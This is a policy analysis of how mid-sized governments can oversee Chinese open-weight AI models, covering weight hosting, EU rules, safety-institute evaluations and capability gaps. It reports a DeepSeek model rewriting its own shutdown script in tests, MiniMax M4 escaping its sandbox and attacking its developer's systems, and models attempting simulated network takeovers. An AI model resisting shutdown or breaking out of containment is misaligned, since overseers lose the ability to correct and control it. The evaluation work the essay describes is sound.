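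That exception makes sense for privacy, because a company in Milan can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own machines without sending data to China. But a model run locally keeps any dangerous abilities it has, and it can lose protections. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

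DeepSeek releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell them. Even if a regulator fined DeepSeek or blocked its app, copies of the models in Milan would keep working.

Governments can instead place duties on the people and companies within their territory who handle the weights.

| Who | What a government could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
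| Sites that share weights | Take down a model that a safety institute finds dangerous | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies that run models for customers | Check who the customers are, keep filters on and look for attacks | People with their own machines |
| Companies that adapt a model | Test and document the changed version | Versions that people post anonymously |
| Hospitals, banks and ministries | Record which models they use, test them and keep a fallback | Criminals |

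Cloud companies matter most for the largest models, because few people can run these at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the weights need:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about ten of them. Most attackers would have to rent that hardware, and a cloud company can ask who they are. This check doesn't apply to smaller models, which keep improving.

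The EU has already moved some duties to companies it can reach. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the new version if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. A Chinese developer therefore cannot exempt its European customers from the AI Act by excluding the EU in its licence.

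These duties can be unfair, since a small Italian software company may have to answer for a model whose training it never saw. ORF Middle East points out that the training data and methods stay secret even when the weights are public. Removing a model's refusals can also take so little compute that it falls far below the one-third threshold.

Governments also need to know where the models are used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Middle powers could start with a register of the models used in essential services, where they already have inspectors. It would help them find a dangerous model quickly, and it would show which services would suffer if Beijing stopped new releases.

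The committee also concluded that Chinese developers had begun to make money from the dependence that open weights create. If they come to rely on revenue from paid services abroad, host governments will gain leverage because they can withhold access to customers. For example, a developer with paying customers in Seoul has more reason to answer Korean officials than one that only posts model weights online.

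### Testing without permission

An open-weight developer cannot stop a safety institute from testing its model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, tested the model on its own cloud servers, and published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks after the release. A Korean or Canadian institute could have done the same without an agreement with Z.ai or approval from Washington.

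GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in the ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hacking ability, so a foreign government would have known little about either without tests like these.

The disadvantage is that anyone could have had a copy of the model for three weeks by the time CAISI published its findings. Some developers now offer a model as a hosted service before they publish the weights, which leaves time to test it first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

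Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated takeover of a company network that AISI had used to test Mythos, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the takeover once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They could warn defenders before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to delay the release.

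### How far behind the open models are

The gap between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this gap by matching open models with closed models of similar hacking ability and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

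CAISI compares abilities more broadly. It treats models like students sitting the same exam and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On this scale, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time.

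DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It had settled on its tests before seeing the results, and some of them are not public, so developers cannot prepare for them.

The newest measurement is of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched in October and had its weights released in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

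| Open model | Tester | What the test covered | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Tests it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
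| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | Three simulated network attacks | Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

As part of its AI strategy, the White House has instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Middle powers might therefore suspect CAISI of making those models look worse than they are. But when CAISI and the British institute tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, both found that its closest match on at least some tests was Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

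Forecasts have been less reliable. When Kimi K3 launched, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. In the joint test a few days later, the model was well behind on hacking, though that is only one kind of ability.

A model a few months behind the leader can still be much less capable. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about 36%. But the leader's current abilities still reach everyone within months.

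### What Chinese companies have promised

The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had published no safety framework by late 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed. The commitments seem to have changed little at Z.ai, which published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 two years after signing.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These included similar promises, such as to test models and be more open about risks. Foreign governments have no role in checking whether the companies keep these promises.

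DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews reports that a model will now need separate approvals for the hosted service and for the release of its weights. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. It also refers to "red lines" in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

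Separate approvals are an improvement, because filters can make a hosted model safer but cannot protect its weights. DeepSeek's reliance on comparisons is more worrying. Like Google DeepMind's framework, it lets a developer justify a release by pointing to other companies' models.

The phrase "systemic risk" is also central to the EU's AI Act, and the AI Office had sent questions to companies in Asia in August. European pressure may have contributed to the policy, though no public document connects the two. Concordia's shutdown test, published about a week before the policy, is another possible cause.

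Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some of its new M4 model's abilities in the public version after M4 escaped its sandbox and attacked the company's own systems during tests. MiniMax plans to offer the restricted abilities to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Foreign defenders would then lack access, much as they did when Washington reserved Mythos 5 for American organisations.

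### A gap in the norms or an early warning

Chinese developers may undo whatever middle powers achieve with American ones. An attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, and Chinese models are cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, though V4 didn't get as far. American developers can also cite Chinese competition as a reason to loosen their own rules, and a government that burdens only American companies may push its citizens toward Chinese models, which it can influence even less.

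On the other reading, Chinese developers follow American ones. If an ability appears first in a closed model, institutes can study it and defenders can repair their systems before an open model has it. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, which Beijing denies. If the committee is right, better protection of American models would also give institutes and defenders more time. Norms for American developers would then still be worthwhile even if no Chinese company followed them, because they determine how much the world learns in the months before an open model catches up.

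The evidence on hacking so far favours the second reading. Defenders had about five months between the launch of Mythos 5 in June and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. But many foreign organisations had no access to Mythos 5 for part of that time, and AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A middle power benefits from the delay only if its institutes and companies can use the closed models, so how much advance warning it gets about Chinese models depends partly on the US government.

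Five months is also too short for some defences. A bank can repair its software in that time, but a country cannot develop and stockpile a vaccine. For biological risks, middle powers would still need Chinese developers to withhold dangerous weights, or Beijing to make them do so.

Chinese companies also may not lag behind American ones in every field. MiniMax reports that M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. It announced this within days of Anthropic and OpenAI disclosing that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The schemes M4 broke may be much less important than those the American companies studied. But MiniMax has restricted some of M4's abilities, so a foreign institute that tests the public version may miss the abilities it most needs to know about.
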